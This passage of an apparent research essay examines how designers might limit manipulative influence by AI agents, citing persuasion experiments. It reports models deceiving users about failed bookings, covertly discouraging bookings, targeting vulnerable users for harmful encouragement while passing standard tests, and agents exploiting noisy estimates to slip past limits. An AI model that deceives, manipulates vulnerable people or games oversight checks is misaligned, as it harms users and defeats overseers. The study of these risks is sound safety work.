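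However, removing evidence also changed other routes, because the model then told more stories and appealed to empathy more often. The comparisons had a good chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least about 6 or 7 points, so the other ingredients may have made smaller contributions.

Information can also mislead. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models argue about 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults and measured the total effects on their attitudes. Telling a model to rely on facts and evidence, rather than simply to be persuasive, raised its average effect from 8.3 to 10.6 percentage points. The number of checkable claims in a conversation explained 44 percent of the variation in effects between conditions. But only 62 percent of the claims by one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o were accurate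 under the instruction to use facts, compared with 78 percent under other instructions.

If the graph had a single node for information, the constraint would permit false claims along with true ones. The designer would need separate nodes for true and false claims, and some way to check claims at scale. Splitting the routes can also reintroduce the recanting witness problem. For example, a warm tone may make users read more closely, and close reading may both teach them more facts and make them fonder of the assistant and readier to agree.

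Another fix is to restrict the agent's conduct instead of its effects. Akbulut and colleagues used a language model to count eight manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, in the conversations about public policy. Gemini used at least one in 30.3 percent of its replies when instructed to use them, and in 8.8 percent when given only a hidden goal. Yet the two versions often did not differ significantly in how many people changed their beliefs or acted. Banning these tactics would respect people's reasoning but might not reduce the agent's influence.

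The experiments also do not show which tactics work, because Akbulut and colleagues did not assign individual tactics at random. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less belief change, and attacks on other groups with more, but a model may appeal to fear mainly when the other person is already resisting.

Requiring the agent to reveal its aim may be easier. In the conspiracy experiment, announcing the aim in advance did not detectably weaken the effect. A designer could permit any influence that remains after the aim is disclosed, on the grounds that it doesn't depend on concealment. This would not protect people from an agent that discloses its aim but makes false claims to achieve it.

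### Errors and missing routes

Estimation errors matter more for a capable agent than for a fixed decision rule, because the agent searches for actions that appear to satisfy the constraint. Suppose it considers 1,000 messages, each with a true effect of 1.0 through persuasion, and the limit is 0.2. If the estimates have a standard error of 0.5, about 55 messages will appear to meet the limit. The agent then picks the best of those 55, so it breaks the limit even though the estimates are correct on average.

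The cautious rule, which requires an upper bound to meet the limit, makes such mistakes rarer. With a 95 percent bound, fewer than one of the 1,000 messages would pass on average. But an agent that can write a million messages would still find several hundred that pass. Testing the apparently safe messages again on new users helps more, because only about three of the 55 would pass a second trial of the same size. A second trial also exposes more people to messages that may manipulate them.

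Carroll and colleagues' simulation shows a related problem. They also trained recommenders on a model of users learned from past behaviour, then compared the model's predictions with the simulation's true values. For the recommender with no penalty, the model implied a gain of 5.0 from changing preferences, relative to random recommendations, but the true gain was 8.2. For the recommender with a penalty, the implied gain was 1.4 and the true gain was 1.1. The model was less accurate for the recommender that relied more on changing people. It still ranked the two correctly, but a designer who used it to enforce a limit of 6 would have approved both, even though the unpenalised recommender's true gain was above the limit.

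An agent may also find routes the designer left out of the graph. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to earn approval from simulated users. In one task, users asked it to book a trip, but the booking tool always failed, which the users couldn't see. The model learned to tell them the booking had succeeded.

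Williams and colleagues then used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The model being trained stopped lying, but learned instead to gain approval by talking users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such weather. This was harder to detect than the lies.

In a second task, the model advised simulated users who were tempted by drugs, theft or violence. Williams and colleagues set up the task so that only 2 percent of users were likely to reward the model for encouraging them. The model learned to recognize these users from their descriptions and encouraged them, while giving the others sensible advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not distinguish it from the original model. These experiments measure how a model behaves towards simulated users, so they don't show its effect on real people's attitudes,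 either in total or along a particular path.

A limit on the average effect can permit large effects on a few people, even when no gains and losses cancel out. If an agent influences only 2 percent of its users, a limit of 0.5 points on the average effect permits an effect of 25 points on each of those users. Separate limits for vulnerable groups would help, but estimates for small groups are noisy, and an agent can pick out people by cues that the designer never recorded.

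To look for missing routes, the designer can randomly assign some people to the baseline and compare them with people who use the agent. This detects a change in whatever the designer measures, whichever route produced it, but it can't show whether the agent informed people or manipulated them. The designer can also inspect the agent's messages. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) points out that hidden persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot says, so independent auditors could look for it. The auditors would need access to the chatbot and some idea of which topics to test.

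### Small changes that add up

Limiting how much an agent can change a person at each step does not limit the total change. With a stepwise baseline, the reference point moves with the person, so their support for a policy could rise by 1 point a week, staying within a weekly limit of 1 point, and be 52 points higher after a year.

The total also depends on how quickly influence fades. In an experiment with GPT-4o, Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025 that 36 to 42 percent of the effect of a single conversation remained after a month. Suppose an agent moves someone by a small amount L every day, and 40 percent of each change is left after 30 days. A single follow-up at 30 days is not enough to determine whether that 40 percent will keep fading. If each change shrinks by the same percentage every day, the total levels off at about 33 times L. If 60 percent of each change disappears quickly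 and the rest is permanent, the total passes 140 times L within a year and keeps growing.

Velez and colleagues tested accumulation more directly. They built a chatbot and randomly assigned 3,160 American voters to three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's own position on universal basic income (a regular payment from the government to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation at the end.

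Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. The effect of the hidden persuasion did not clearly grow across weekly surveys. The 0.034 figure is a total effect of having the persuasive chatbot, averaged over everyone assigned to it, including the 40 percent for whom the topic never came up. The estimated effect was 0.068 among those who heard the argument because of their assignment.

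This result is reassuring about one cautious instruction on one topic. It is weaker evidence about whether persuasion accumulates across conversations, because users averaged only two or three that mentioned basic income, depending on which side the chatbot argued. Users whose earlier conversations offered more openings to raise the topic had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as users with few openings, and were no more persuaded. But the chatbot followed a fixed instruction to be subtle, and an agent that learned from each user's reactions might persuade more effectively.

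Repeated contact can also change more than attitudes. *Tailored to you* (2026) offers some evidence of this. In the study, 992 people asked language models for advice daily for five days, and those whose model drew on personal information or past conversations differed from the rest in how they sought advice and shared information. A cap on political attitudes would not cover a growing habit of relying on the agent.

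Training an agent to consider only the immediate step, as Farquhar, Varma and colleagues do in MONA, removes its reason to plan long-term influence, but changes in people's preferences can still accumulate. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, the recommender that considered only the next step still gained 3.7 points from changed preferences, a little under half as much as the one that planned ahead. Williams and colleagues trained over as many as ten steps and found no significant increase in harmful behaviour compared with one or two. They attribute this to unstable training, so better methods might give a different result.

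The direct fix is to cap the total change since a fixed date, measured against a group of people who stay on the baseline. This brings back the incentive to offset, because the agent can make room under the cap by steering people back. Adding a limit on the change at each step would restrict this steering, but it would also make honest corrections harder.

Enforcing the budget also requires large experiments. The estimated eight-week effect is 0.034 standard deviations, but its 95 percent interval reaches 0.069, so a cautious designer with a limit of 0.05 could not approve the chatbot. If the estimate stayed the same, approval would require about 12,400 respondents instead of 2,566. A company that replaced its model during the eight weeks would have to restart the experiment.
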